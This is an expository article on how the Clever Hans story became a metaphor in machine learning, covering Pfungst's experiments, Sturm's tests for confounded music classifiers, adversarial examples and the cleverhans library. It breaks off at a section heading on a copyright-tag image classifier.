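# Clever Hans as a metaphor in machine learning before 2019

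## Clever Hans and the problem of confounded tests

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that became famous in 1904 because it seemed able to do arithmetic. When its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked a question, Hans tapped out the answer with a forefoot, usually correctly. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans could not count. The horse watched whoever asked the question and stopped tapping when that person made a tiny, unconscious movement. Psychologists have used the story ever since as a warning about badly controlled experiments.

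Machine-learning researchers later used the name for programs that get the right answers in a test, but not in the way the testers intended. Three pieces of work from 2014 to 2016 became associated with it. In *On horses in MIR*, the music researcher Bob Sturm (2014) used the word "horse" for a system that appears to solve a problem but relies on irrelevant characteristics that coincide with the right answers. The cleverhans software library, which tests models against deliberately altered inputs, was named after Hans. In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. They did not mention Hans at the time, but applied the name in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019).

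### The horse and its teacher

Von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent about four years teaching Hans much as one would teach a child. He set wooden pins on the ground, named the number, and at first had the horse's foot lifted that many times. He taught multiplication with a schoolroom counting frame. He rewarded correct answers with bread or carrots and did not use a whip. By 1904 Hans was giving free performances every day at about noon in a courtyard between apartment houses.

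*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English edition of the full investigation, lists what visitors saw. Asked for two fifths plus a half, Hans tapped 9 and then 10. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators judged him to be at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

The facts did not fit the obvious suspicion of fraud very well. Von Osten took no money, and he let other people question the horse while he was away. Schillings, a zoologist and traveller, arrived as a sceptic but was convinced after getting correct answers without von Osten. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager and several scientists, examined the performance and reported no tricks. The psychologist Carl Stumpf, a member of the group, explains in the introduction to Pfungst's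 book that they had asked only whether anybody was helping the horse on purpose. Many readers nonetheless took the report to mean that Hans could think.

### Pfungst's two controls

Stumpf began a more detailed investigation that October, with Pfungst in charge of the experiments. Pfungst first tested whether Hans could answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. The experimenters showed Hans cards with numbers that no one present could see and asked him to tap the number. Hans was right in 8% of 49 such tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that a tired or sulky horse could not account for the difference. In one pair of trials with von Osten as the questioner, Hans tapped 14 for an unseen 8, then tapped 8 once von Osten knew the number.

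To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans had heard both. He answered 3 of the 31 problems correctly. When the experimenters repeated the problems knowing the answers, he got 29 right.

To find out what Hans needed from the people nearby, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders as a second control. The questioner stood where the horse could hear but not see him, then stepped into view and asked again. Hans struggled to look, which made some trials hard to classify, so Pfungst sorted all 102 by whether the horse had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 trials where he had certainly not seen the questioner, 89% of the 56 where he had, and 18% of the 11 doubtful ones. Since Hans wore the blinders throughout, discomfort could not explain the failures.

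Blinding the horse and using a questioner who did not know the answers were both controls that could easily fail. With an earlier, smaller set of blinders, it was doubtful in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans could see the questioner, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which the horse could not see. By that count, Hans answered about half the questions correctly without seeing the questioner, and no one would have suspected a visual cue. In a test on calendar dates, the questioner did not know the answers, yet Hans got 4 of 14 right. It then emerged that the horse's keeper was standing nearby and happened to know those four.

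Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch Hans's foot, and this made Hans start tapping. When the count reached the number the questioner expected, his head jerked very slightly upward, and Hans stopped. The questioner then straightened up. These movements were so small that even spectators who had been told what to look for denied there were any. Pfungst had been making them too, but noticed only after seeing them in von Osten.

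He then produced the movements on purpose, which is the most convincing part of the investigation. Hans started tapping when Pfungst merely stooped to write a note. If Pfungst asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, Hans gave 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind came out the same way. The movements worked even when the questioner stood with his back to the horse. Some retellings have lost this detail. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), for example, describes Hans as reading facial expressions. Pfungst found that raised eyebrows seemed to work, but he could not rule out that the head had moved with them.

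Pfungst was not present for Hans's lessons, but he gave a plausible reconstruction of how the horse learned to stop tapping when his teacher moved. The pins, the counting frame and the spoken words kept changing and meant nothing to Hans. The "one constant element" was the movement of von Osten's body at the last tap, and Hans got a carrot for stopping at that moment. Von Osten thought he was rewarding arithmetic, and nothing in the lessons could have corrected him, because the movement always came when Hans reached the right number. The same was true at every ordinary demonstration, where the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view.

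### Why a test set can share the flaw

The movement of von Osten's head was a confound, a characteristic that accompanies the right answer but is not what the task is about. Machine learning is exposed to confounds because of how practitioners usually build and test a classifier, a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a recording, to one of a list of categories. They start with a collection of labeled examples and treat the labels, called the ground truth, as the right answers. They then split the collection, often at random, into a training set, which they use to adjust the classifier, and a test set, which they hold back to measure it afterwards. They measure it with a figure of merit, which is any score for how much of the ground truth the classifier reproduces. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly.

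Suppose a collection holds 1,000 recordings of birdsong, half of wrens and half of robins. One contributor supplied most of the wren recordings, using a microphone with a faint hum, so the hum is in 95% of the wren recordings and 5% of the robin recordings. The builders train three classifiers on 800 recordings and test them on the other 200. The first memorises the training recordings and guesses on everything else. The second outputs "wren" when there is a hum and "robin" otherwise. The third goes by the song and is wrong 10% of the time. Someone later tests all three on new recordings, again half wrens and half robins, from microphones that do not hum.

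| Classifier | Training set | Test set | Fresh recordings without the hum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the examples | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Detects the hum | about 95% | about 95% | 50% |
| Recognises the song | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |

The first classifier is a case of overfitting. It relies on accidents of particular training examples that do not recur elsewhere in the collection, and test sets exist to catch this failure. The hum, however, is a regularity of the whole collection, so a random split puts it in the training and test sets in roughly the same proportion. Any further test set from the same collection would also give about 95%. Gathering more data in the same way would not help, since even a million such recordings would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

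With equal numbers of wren and robin recordings, the hum detector's accuracy depends only on how often the hum occurs in each group. If the hum occurs in a share *p* of the wren recordings and a share *q* of the robin recordings, the accuracy is (*p* + 1 − *q*) / 2. With *p* at 0.95 and *q* at 0.05, that is 0.95. Whenever *p* equals *q*, it is exactly one half, however common the hum is. If the enthusiast had recorded the robins instead, the same detector's accuracy would be 0.05, far worse than chance.

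The hum detector scores about five points higher than the song recogniser on the test set, so builders who keep the highest-scoring classifier will discard the only one of the three that can distinguish a wren from a robin.

The 95% test score accurately predicts how the classifier will do on more recordings from the same sources, which is enough for someone who wants nothing else. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) goes too far in predicting that predictors of the Clever Hans type "will certainly fail" in the real world. Whether they fail depends on whether the confound is still present when people use them, and the test score can't be used to determine that.

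Hans had been retested in the same uninformative way. About forty people got answers from the horse, but only a few got them reliably. The public took correct answers given to strangers in the master's absence as independent confirmation. But the strangers who succeeded, like the master, leaned forward to watch the horse's foot and looked up at the right moment, so their tests had the same confound.

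### From "not luck" to "able"

People who read ability off a test score are relying on an argument with three steps:

1. The system reproduces far more of the ground truth than random labelling would.
2. Therefore its score is not luck.
3. Therefore it has the ability that the task calls for.

The move from the first step to the second is ordinary statistics, and it is sound with enough test examples. Luck could not explain Hans's 98% on numerals that the questioner knew. The move from the second to the third also requires the premise, usually unstated, that the right answers could not have been reached another way, such as through a confound. The public of 1904 made a similar leap from a different starting point. They went from "no tricks" to "the horse can think" without considering that someone might be giving a signal unintentionally.

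Researchers have drawn this inference in published work. *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) gives examples from research on music genre, where systems label recordings as disco, blues and so on. Tzanetakis and Cook (2002) found that their systems beat random choice, and concluded that their features, the numerical descriptions of sound the systems used, carried information about genre and therefore about musical content in general. Tsunoo and colleagues (2009) argued that their features held enough information to classify genre because the accuracy was significantly above the random baseline. Both conclusions may be true, but in the example of the humming microphone, equally good evidence would support the claim that background noise carries information about the species of birds.

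Sturm (2014), in *The State of the Art Ten Years After*, points out that a system can reproduce every label in a dataset without using criteria relevant to genre, so a higher score does not show that it uses them. Neither does a significance test, which addresses only whether the score could be due to chance. An experiment like Pfungst's can help show which criteria the system uses, because it separates the right answer from the suspected cue and tests which one the system's responses follow.

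Pfungst held that if Hans had succeeded with questioners who did not know the answer, this would have proved independent thought and the examination could have ended. This seems too generous, because a horse with a good enough memory for small sums would also have passed, and some critics in 1904 thought Hans had simply learned his answers by heart. Each control rules out only some explanations, and the experimenter has to think of the others.

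The comparison with Hans was circulating among people who work on such systems before 2014, and Sturm was using it in print and in lectures by 2013. In *The Crisis of Evaluation in MIR*, the abstract of a talk in Vienna that October, Sturm (2013) charged that researchers in music information retrieval, the field that builds software to extract information from music, had in much of their work unknowingly built, tuned and advertised "horses" instead of solutions. Sturm partly blamed researchers who trusted a dataset because many others used it, or who equated standardised evaluation with scientific evaluation. The abstract mentions Clever Hans in a parenthesis, as an illustration, and does not present the comparison as new. Sturm also promised several alternative evaluation methods that could distinguish the horses from the solutions.

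## Sturm's test for "horses" in music software

Bob Sturm confused much of the audience at ISMIR, the main conference of music information retrieval, in October 2014 when he began talking about "horses" partway through a presentation. The term referred to systems that, like Clever Hans, get their right answers from a confound. Sturm explained it afterwards on the conference's discussion forum, quoting an article published that year.

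Sturm added that the word is not an insult. Whether a "horse" is any good depends on the use case, which states what the system is for and what counts as success. The phone app Shazam, for example, names a song by matching a ten-second snippet against a database of audio fingerprints. This requires no understanding of music, but Shazam is not a "horse" because it only has to find the matching recording. The same program would be a "horse" if someone advertised it as a judge of musical style.

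### From odd mistakes to a method

The work behind the 2014 article began with a closer look at high-scoring genre classifiers. In *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, Sturm (2012) rebuilt two leading systems and tested them on GTZAN, a widely used dataset of 1,000 half-minute excerpts in ten genres. The systems labeled about 78% and 82% of the excerpts correctly.

Sturm retrained each system ten times on different parts of the data and looked for excerpts that got the same wrong label every time. Among the 100 disco excerpts, one system had ten such excerpts and the other had twelve. Some of these errors were understandable. For example, both systems labeled a slow duet by Barbra Streisand and Donna Summer, with only piano and strings behind it, as classical. One system also labeled ABBA's "Dancing Queen" as rock all ten times, which is harder to excuse.

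Sturm then filtered the sound. People can recognise country music on AM radio as easily as on FM, so a mild change in the balance of frequencies should not affect the label. By switching narrow frequency bands on and off, he got one system to apply all ten genre labels to a single western swing song by Bob Wills, and the other system to apply eight. The changes to the sound were often minor.

Finally, Sturm made random combinations of four sample loops from Apple's GarageBand, kept those that a system confidently labeled as a particular genre, and played them to people, who could not recognize the genres. This result is weaker evidence than the filtering, because random collages are unlike anything in the training data. A classifier could use sensible criteria on real music and still be overconfident about a collage.

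Sturm extended the study to three systems in 2013 and argued that precision, recall and confusion tables have the same weakness as accuracy. *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) then introduced a way to explain a system's score. Two experiments, modeled on the controlled tests of Clever Hans, showed how three state-of-the-art systems got excellent scores without using musical knowledge.

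*How music listening programs can be easily fooled* (2015), Sturm's popular article about this research, described a system that labeled seven rhythms with 88% accuracy but did no better than chance after slight changes to the tempo. Sturm compared the changes to blindfolding Hans. A closer parallel is Pfungst's trick of staying bent over until the fourteenth tap, because changing the tempo makes the cue point to the wrong answer rather than removing it, as a blindfold does.

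### Inflation and deflation

In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm worked through a full example. The core of it is a procedure that anyone can apply to a classifier without looking inside it:

1. Choose an irrelevant transformation, which is a change to the input that leaves the right answer as it was, for the use in question.
2. "Deflate" the score. Take each item that the system labels correctly and apply the transformation in growing amounts until the label is wrong.
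3. "Inflate" the score. Take each item that the system labels wrongly and do the same until the label is right.
4. Infer the cue. If small changes of one kind can ruin or perfect the score, while large changes of another kind do little, the system depends on something that the small changes alter.

Sturm applied this to BALLROOM, a dataset of 698 half-minute recordings from a website about ballroom dancing. Its labels are cha cha, jive, quickstep, rumba, samba, tango and waltz. Simon Dixon and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in 2004, wanted software to learn the repeating rhythmic patterns typical of each dance. Sturm trained a deep neural network on 492 of the recordings, using algorithms that had won a 2013 competition for labeling Latin music. The network labeled 190 of the other 206 correctly.

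Before running any experiments, Sturm worked out that the system could only be using timing. Its features compare each ten-second stretch of sound with copies of itself delayed by up to four seconds, which brings out anything that repeats. The calculation discards the details that would identify a melody, a harmony or an instrument.

The experiment confirmed this. Sturm shifted the pitch of the test recordings without changing their timing, and separately stretched or compressed them in time without changing their pitch, in steps of 1%. Pitch shifts of up to 16% had little effect. But tempo changes of at most 5 or 6% could raise the score to 100% or lower it to 14.3%, which is what random guessing among seven labels would give. A 5% change makes a 30-second recording 1.5 seconds longer or shorter. When Sturm altered cha cha recordings to lower the score, an average increase of only 3.7 beats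 per minute was enough to make the system label most of them tango, even though their rhythmic patterns had not changed.

### Tempo, or something close to it

To test how well tempo alone could predict the labels, Sturm built a classifier that gave each recording the label of the training recording nearest to it in tempo. It did far better than chance, but confused some dances with similar tempos. Sturm then doubled the listed tempos for cha cha, rumba and the slower waltzes, and halved them for jive, quickstep and samba. After these changes, the classifier reproduced about as much of the ground truth as the neural network did.

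The comparison with the adjusted version is slightly unfair, because deciding whether to double or halve a tempo requires knowing the label. A working system would need another cue to make that choice, and Sturm suspected that the neural network had learned to use one.

Sturm used artificial recordings to help separate tempo from rhythm. He generated 200 tracks of identical noise bursts, repeating steadily at rates from 50 to 260 a minute. All had the same trivial rhythm, but the system assigned them different dance labels with high confidence, depending on the rate. Many of the rates matched the tempo of the assigned dance in the training data, or were half or double that tempo. Stressing every third burst, which gives a track the triple meter of a waltz, did not make the system noticeably more likely to label it "waltz".

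Other results suggest that the cue was not simply beats per minute. Sturm predicted that setting any recording to 130 beats per minute would make the system choose "tango", but found no tempo at which it gave all the test recordings the same label. Sturm also made 6,020 random rhythms with jive instruments at the official tempo for jive. The system labeled 447 of them with maximum confidence. It called only 128 of those jive, and it called 122 waltz and 79 tango, even though tango is much slower than jive. Sturm concluded that the system used some cue closely related to tempo and was not identifying rhythmic patterns.

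A short calculation shows why the usual way of choosing systems would not catch this. Suppose a system truly recognises waltz rhythm and guesses at random among the other six dances. Its average success rate over the seven labels would be

(1 + 6 × 1/6) / 7 = 2/7,

or about 28.5%. That is double the rate for pure guessing but nowhere near the neural network's score. Like the song recogniser in the birdsong example, it would lose out to a system with a better score.

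### A search for failure

Deflation involves changing each recording until the system gives a wrong answer, which can make even a fairly robust system look bad. Suppose that every small change had an independent 10% chance of making a classifier answer wrongly. Trying 12 changes to each recording, from 6% slower to 6% faster, would find a failure for about 72% of recordings, although the classifier would be right 90% of the time after any one change. The fall to chance is therefore a worst case, and does not mean that the system would be guessing if someone played every recording 5% faster.

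The pitch experiment removes much of this worry. It was also a search for failure, over a wider range, but it found very little. Searching alone was therefore not enough to break the system, and the changes had to affect tempo.

Sturm also stretched or compressed all 206 test recordings by the same 32 factors, from 0.85 to 1.15, regardless of how the system answered. The system still labeled about 66% of the altered waltzes correctly, but it mislabeled most of the altered recordings of every other dance. Even for cha cha, it was right only about 47% of the time. These results show how much the system depended on tempo better than a fall to chance does, though they are less dramatic.

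### Sound that nobody can hear

In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016) found a cue in the GTZAN genre data that is much harder to defend than tempo, whose relevance to dance music is debatable. They examined classifiers that other researchers had reported to be 81 to 91% accurate. The classifiers used scattering features, which record how much energy a sound has in each frequency band and, in the more elaborate versions, how that energy fluctuates. Some of the bands were below 20 Hz, too low for people to hear.

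The researchers removed sound below 20 Hz from the test recordings and checked that they could hear no difference. They tried this with an ordinary random split of the data and with a cleaned split, which left out 70 duplicated or distorted recordings and put no artist in both the training and test sets.

| Features | Random split | Random split, filtered | Cleaned split | Cleaned split, filtered |
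|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order scattering | 79.2% | 31.6% | 55.0% | 22.4% |
| Second-order scattering | 88.0% | 50.8% | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Third-order scattering | 83.6% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 53.2% |

This experiment resembles putting blinders on Hans, and the researchers applied the same filter to everything instead of searching for a change that worked. But the drop may have another cause. The classifiers had learned from unfiltered recordings, so the nearly empty low bands may have caused errors even if the classifiers had not relied heavily on those bands before.

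A further experiment makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a decision tree, only on sound below 20 Hz, which is inaudible. It scored 60.4% on the random split, about the same as the 61% that Tzanetakis and Cook reported in 2002 for their best system, which used the audible music. The inaudible band clearly held plenty of information that a classifier could use. But the decision tree scored only 22.5% on the cleaned split, so much of that information was probably about particular artists or duplicated recordings rather than genre.

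### Is it the system's fault?

Defenders of the BALLROOM system could say that going by tempo is perfectly reasonable. Ballroom competitions have official tempos for each dance, and Dixon and colleagues themselves called tempo one of the most important features for telling dances apart. Sturm gave four replies:

- Researchers treat rhythm and tempo as separate things in practice. The rhythm features that Dixon and colleagues proposed do not vary with tempo.
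- The official tempos determine which music is eligible for a competition. They do not define the styles, and several recordings in BALLROOM break them.
- The original task was to learn rhythmic patterns, so calling it dance classification after seeing the results moves the goalposts.
- A user who needs to find or compose characteristic rhythms will get little help from the system, however high its score.

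The last two are the strongest, but they count only against the claim that the system recognises rhythm. Someone who wants to sort recordings like these by dance, and does not mind the software using tempo, can still use it. Sturm's definition allows for this, since the system is a "horse" with respect to rhythmic patterns but may be a sensible solution to a different problem.

In the 2014 forum discussion about Sturm's talk, Thibault Langlois argued that the datasets were most of the problem, and that with some of them it was very hard not to build a "horse". He proposed training on a very large, separate collection and using the familiar dataset only as a test. This would probably help with recording flaws, such as the rumble below 20 Hz, which may not recur in another collection. It would help less with tempo, since cha chas from any source tend to have similar tempos.

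The data created the opportunity in both cases, and Sturm said that the BALLROOM system had learned its cue "through no fault of its own". He did not apply this verdict to the version that won the Latin music competition, because tempo did not appear to be a confound in that dataset. But researchers can't correct a confound they haven't noticed, and inflation and deflation can help them notice it. They could then adjust all the BALLROOM recordings to the same tempo and retrain the system. Sturm left open whether it would then learn rhythm or find another cue.

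Sturm and Collins (2014), in *The Kiki-Bouba Challenge*, suggested starting with simple, well-defined problems that use music composed by algorithms. Researchers then know how the categories differ, because they wrote the rules. However, success on such music may not predict how well a system handles a genre such as disco.

A "horse" can still be useful. Sturm wrote that one might be completely sufficient for its intended application, and that by exposing it, the builders at least learn what to improve. This is fair, as long as they know what the system relies on and can tell when it will stop working.

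### The workshop and later research

Sturm took the idea beyond music with a workshop at Queen Mary University of London on 19 September 2016. The university's *HORSE 2016!* (2016) invited researchers who had found a "horse" in their own field, or a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with nothing behind it. The workshop had ten speakers and an audience of about 60, including some people from industry and government, according to Sturm's account in *Sunday Morning Videos* (2016) on the blog Nuit Blanche. Sturm's opening talk included advice for researchers who learn that their system is a "horse".

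Later music research put more weight on validity, or whether an experiment supports the conclusion people draw from it. Sturm (2016), in *Revisiting Priorities*, distinguished a reliable evaluation, which gives repeatable and statistically sound results, from a relevant one, which logically addresses the question. Measuring accuracy on BALLROOM could be reliable without being relevant to rhythm. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, treated irrelevant transformations as a way to find out what a system relies on. The longer *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) still found a general lack of awareness of validity in the field.

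Other researchers have used the same kind of test, though not necessarily the word "horse". In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) shifted the pitch of recordings to check whether a genre classifier was sensitive to the instruments' tuning, which should not matter to genre.

A more recent example concerns software for detecting AI-generated music. In *The AI music arms race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,000 tracks from an established music collection and 20,000 generated ones, then altered the audio in several ways. They found that resampling it to 22.05 kHz easily fooled a commercial detector. Resampling at that rate removes all sound above about 11 kHz, but it doesn't change whether a person or a machine made the music.

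## The cleverhans library and adversarial examples

Sturm tested systems by changing recordings in ways a listener could name, such as speeding them up or filtering out the lowest frequencies. Meanwhile, computer vision researchers had learned to compute damaging changes from the model itself. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers with excellent test scores would mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input slightly and deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Ian Goodfellow coined the term while co-writing that study. Goodfellow (2018) preferred a broader definition, any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and noted that the field had no standard one.

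### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to make adversarial examples:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. J is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, lists how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel moves by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Training uses a similar calculation, but changes the weights instead of the picture, to lower the loss.

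In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can store. The altered picture looked the same to people, but the classifier GoogLeNet labeled it a gibbon.

### Why tiny changes add up

The researchers explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the input is a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels. That makes 784 inputs, each with a value from 0 for blank paper to 1 for ink. The weights have an average size of 0.05, and some are positive and some negative. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.1 does the most damage by lowering every pixel that has a positive weight and raising every pixel that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same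 way, and it falls by

784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92.

If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. The attack lowers the score to −1.92 and the probability to 13%.

Random noise of the same strength shifts the score much less, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.05 and each pixel moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the score would typically shift by 0.05 × 0.1 × √784, or 0.14. The deliberate shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Photographs have many more than 784, so a much smaller ε can be enough.

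A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% after an attack with ε = 0.25. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A neural network that recognised all ten digits got 89.4% wrong under the same attack, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained this kind of network on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial examples, its error rate under attack fell to 17.9%.

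Adversarial examples made for one model often fool other models, including those with a different design or different training data. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was because models trained for the same task resemble the same linear classifier. When their neural network and a linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

In August 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". That explanation assumes that a network is linear over the short distance between a picture and its adversarial version, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that in deep networks the path between the two crossed many separate linear pieces. The arithmetic still holds for linear models, and the attack still works on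 deep networks, but the reason it works on them is less clear than it seemed in 2016.

### An attack on music classifiers

Sturm helped to connect the two lines of research a year before the library existed. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, attacked neural networks that label music by genre. Their attack took up to 100 small steps for each recording instead of one. They also had to make sure the result was a possible sound, because the networks' input came from overlapping slices of a recording, and changing one slice alone could create numbers that no real recording would produce.

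The researchers trained two kinds of network on a collection of Latin music with ten genre labels. One kind processed about a twentieth of a second of sound at a time. The other was a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns throughout its input, and it processed just over two seconds at a time. The researchers then attacked versions of both kinds that had been trained with and without adversarial examples.

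| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Short slices | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Short slices, trained on adversarial examples | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Convolutional | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The researchers set no effective limit on the size of the changes in this test, but small changes were enough for the short-slice network. On average, the music had about 6,000 times the power of the changes. For the convolutional network, the ratio was only about nine to one, so many of those recordings were more than slightly altered.

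Training on adversarial examples gave little or no protection, unlike in the experiment with digits. Kereliuk and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so densely packed that training on a few of them does not help with the rest. But the tests also differed. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their network with the same one-step method they had used in training, with a fixed ε. Kereliuk and colleagues trained with a one-step method but attacked with the stronger one, which could make changes of any size.

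In another experiment, they used ten excerpts of music, most from songs with horses in their titles, such as Willie Nelson's "A Horse Called Music" and the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses". By distorting an excerpt, they could make a network give it almost any of ten genre labels. The distortion was audible but very minor, and it did not change the pitches, rhythm, lyrics or instruments.

Kereliuk and colleagues considered the attack similar to Sturm's method of irrelevant transformations. They also connected it with Clever Hans and "horses", and with Goodfellow and colleagues' remark that classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples are like a Potemkin village.

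### A shared set of attacks

The conflicting results on adversarial training are hard to interpret because the attacks differed. Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel released cleverhans, a free Python library, to make such results easier to compare. Version 0.1 came out in October 2016 and had only one attack. Reuben Feinman and Ryan Sheatsley joined as authors for version 1.0.0, which came out in December and included tutorials on two attacks.

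A model can do well under attack because it is robust or because the attack is weak. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which the developers revised until 2018, gives this as the reason for a standard implementation. If a researcher writing an attack from scratch types a minus sign where the formula above has a plus, the program will make each picture easier to classify, and the model will look almost invulnerable. The library's developers asked users to report the version, the attack, and settings such as ε, so that others could compare results fairly.

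A good score against a weak attack is misleading in much the same way as Hans's correct answers in the courtyard.

Papernot and Goodfellow (2016) launched an accompanying Clever Hans blog that December with the post *Breaking things is easy*. They wrote that researchers knew many ways to attack machine-learning models but very few ways to defend them, and they hoped for more effective defenses within a year. The blog was about security in general, including attacks that tamper with training data or extract private information from a model. Apart from the blog's name, the opening post does not mention the horse.

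The CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto later took over the library. The latest release, version 4.0.0, dates from 24 July 2021, according to Snyk's *cleverhans* package page. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 130 contributors in total but no code changes in the most recent year it covers. Adversarial robustness was still unsolved in 2025 and 2026, both for image classifiers and language models, which attackers can manipulate with carefully chosen text.

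### Where the name came from

In the README for version 1.0.0, the CleverHans developers traced the name to a talk by Sturm, "Clever Hans, Clever Algorithms: Are Your Machine Learnings Learning What You Think?", and to Sturm's 2014 article on testing for "horses". They used the Clever Hans story as a metaphor for systems that may score very well on test data that resembles their training data, but "do not actually understand the underlying task and perform poorly on other inputs". Version 4.0.0 has the same explanation.

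The developers mentioned that Hans read social cues, but they drew a lesson about failure on unfamiliar inputs. Sturm's definition of a "horse" also requires a confound.

Goodfellow used the story elsewhere with a similar emphasis. In slides for a Berkeley lecture on 5 October 2016, Goodfellow (2016) credited Sturm on a slide about Clever Hans and titled the next one "Wrong almost everywhere". Popular Science's *Fooling the machine*, a feature about adversarial examples, begins with Hans and reports Goodfellow's comparison of the horse to neural networks, which in his view do not really learn an idea, only how to recognise when they have found the right one. The feature says Hans stopped when the trainer and crowd broke into cheers, which is not what Pfungst found.

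### Does the name fit?

The name suits the lesson the developers drew, that a classifier's test score does not show how it will perform under attack, just as Hans's correct answers in the courtyard did not show how badly he would do in blinders. Goodfellow and colleagues had made the same point in 2014, writing that labeling test data correctly does not imply that a model understands its task.

The comparison with Hans is weaker when it comes to explaining correct answers. Hans's cue was present at every ordinary demonstration and explains his success. An attacker usually designs an adversarial change for one particular input. The change is not in the ordinary test set, so it cannot explain a high test score.

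Pfungst did something closer to an attack when he stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap. But he already suspected that Hans was following a particular movement, and the horse's wrong answer helped confirm it. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel at once, and an attacker can use it without knowing what the model relies on. A successful attack may not reveal the cue, and there may be no confound at all. The linear model in the example above is vulnerable because small changes to hundreds of inputs add up, and it would be vulnerable even if its training data had no confounds.

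Kereliuk and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that they had "no idea" whether their Latin music networks were using irrelevant characteristics. In their other experiments, they noticed that the altered recordings differed from the originals mainly at high frequencies, which suggests a possible cue. To confirm it, they would have needed a separate test, such as filtering those frequencies out of every recording.

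Levine's *Adversarial Examples*, a set of lecture slides for a Berkeley course, borrowed the Hans story from Goodfellow to show how the usual method of training and testing can go wrong. It treated adversarial examples as a related but separate problem.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave the strongest reason to connect adversarial examples with the Clever Hans effect. It argued that images contain patterns that help predict the label but that people do not notice, and that a tiny alteration can reverse these patterns. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, and an attacker can then exploit it.

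To test this, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a new label at random for each training picture and altered the picture slightly so that an existing classifier gave it that label. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with their new labels. To a person, most of these pictures looked mislabeled, such as a dog with the label "cat". Yet the new classifier labeled 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% expected from guessing.

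A little of that score could have come from visible features that the alterations had strengthened. To avoid this problem, the researchers also ran a version in which they changed the labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A classifier that learned the visible features of dogs would then call the dogs in the test set cats. The new classifier still classified 43.7% of the test set correctly, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of each class.

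This makes a vulnerable classifier look more like Hans, who followed a movement that spectators could not see. But Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputed how useful the patterns are, and proposed judging them by whether they help under different training methods.

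A pattern that helps a classifier predict labels may not be a confound. Ilyas and colleagues argued that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. If a pattern occurs in photographs of cats from any source, relying on it seems strange to people but is quite different from relying on a humming microphone. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because its scores come from CIFAR-10's own test set, which would share any confound with the training pictures. Photographs from an independent source would provide a better test.

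## The image classifier that relied on a copyright tag

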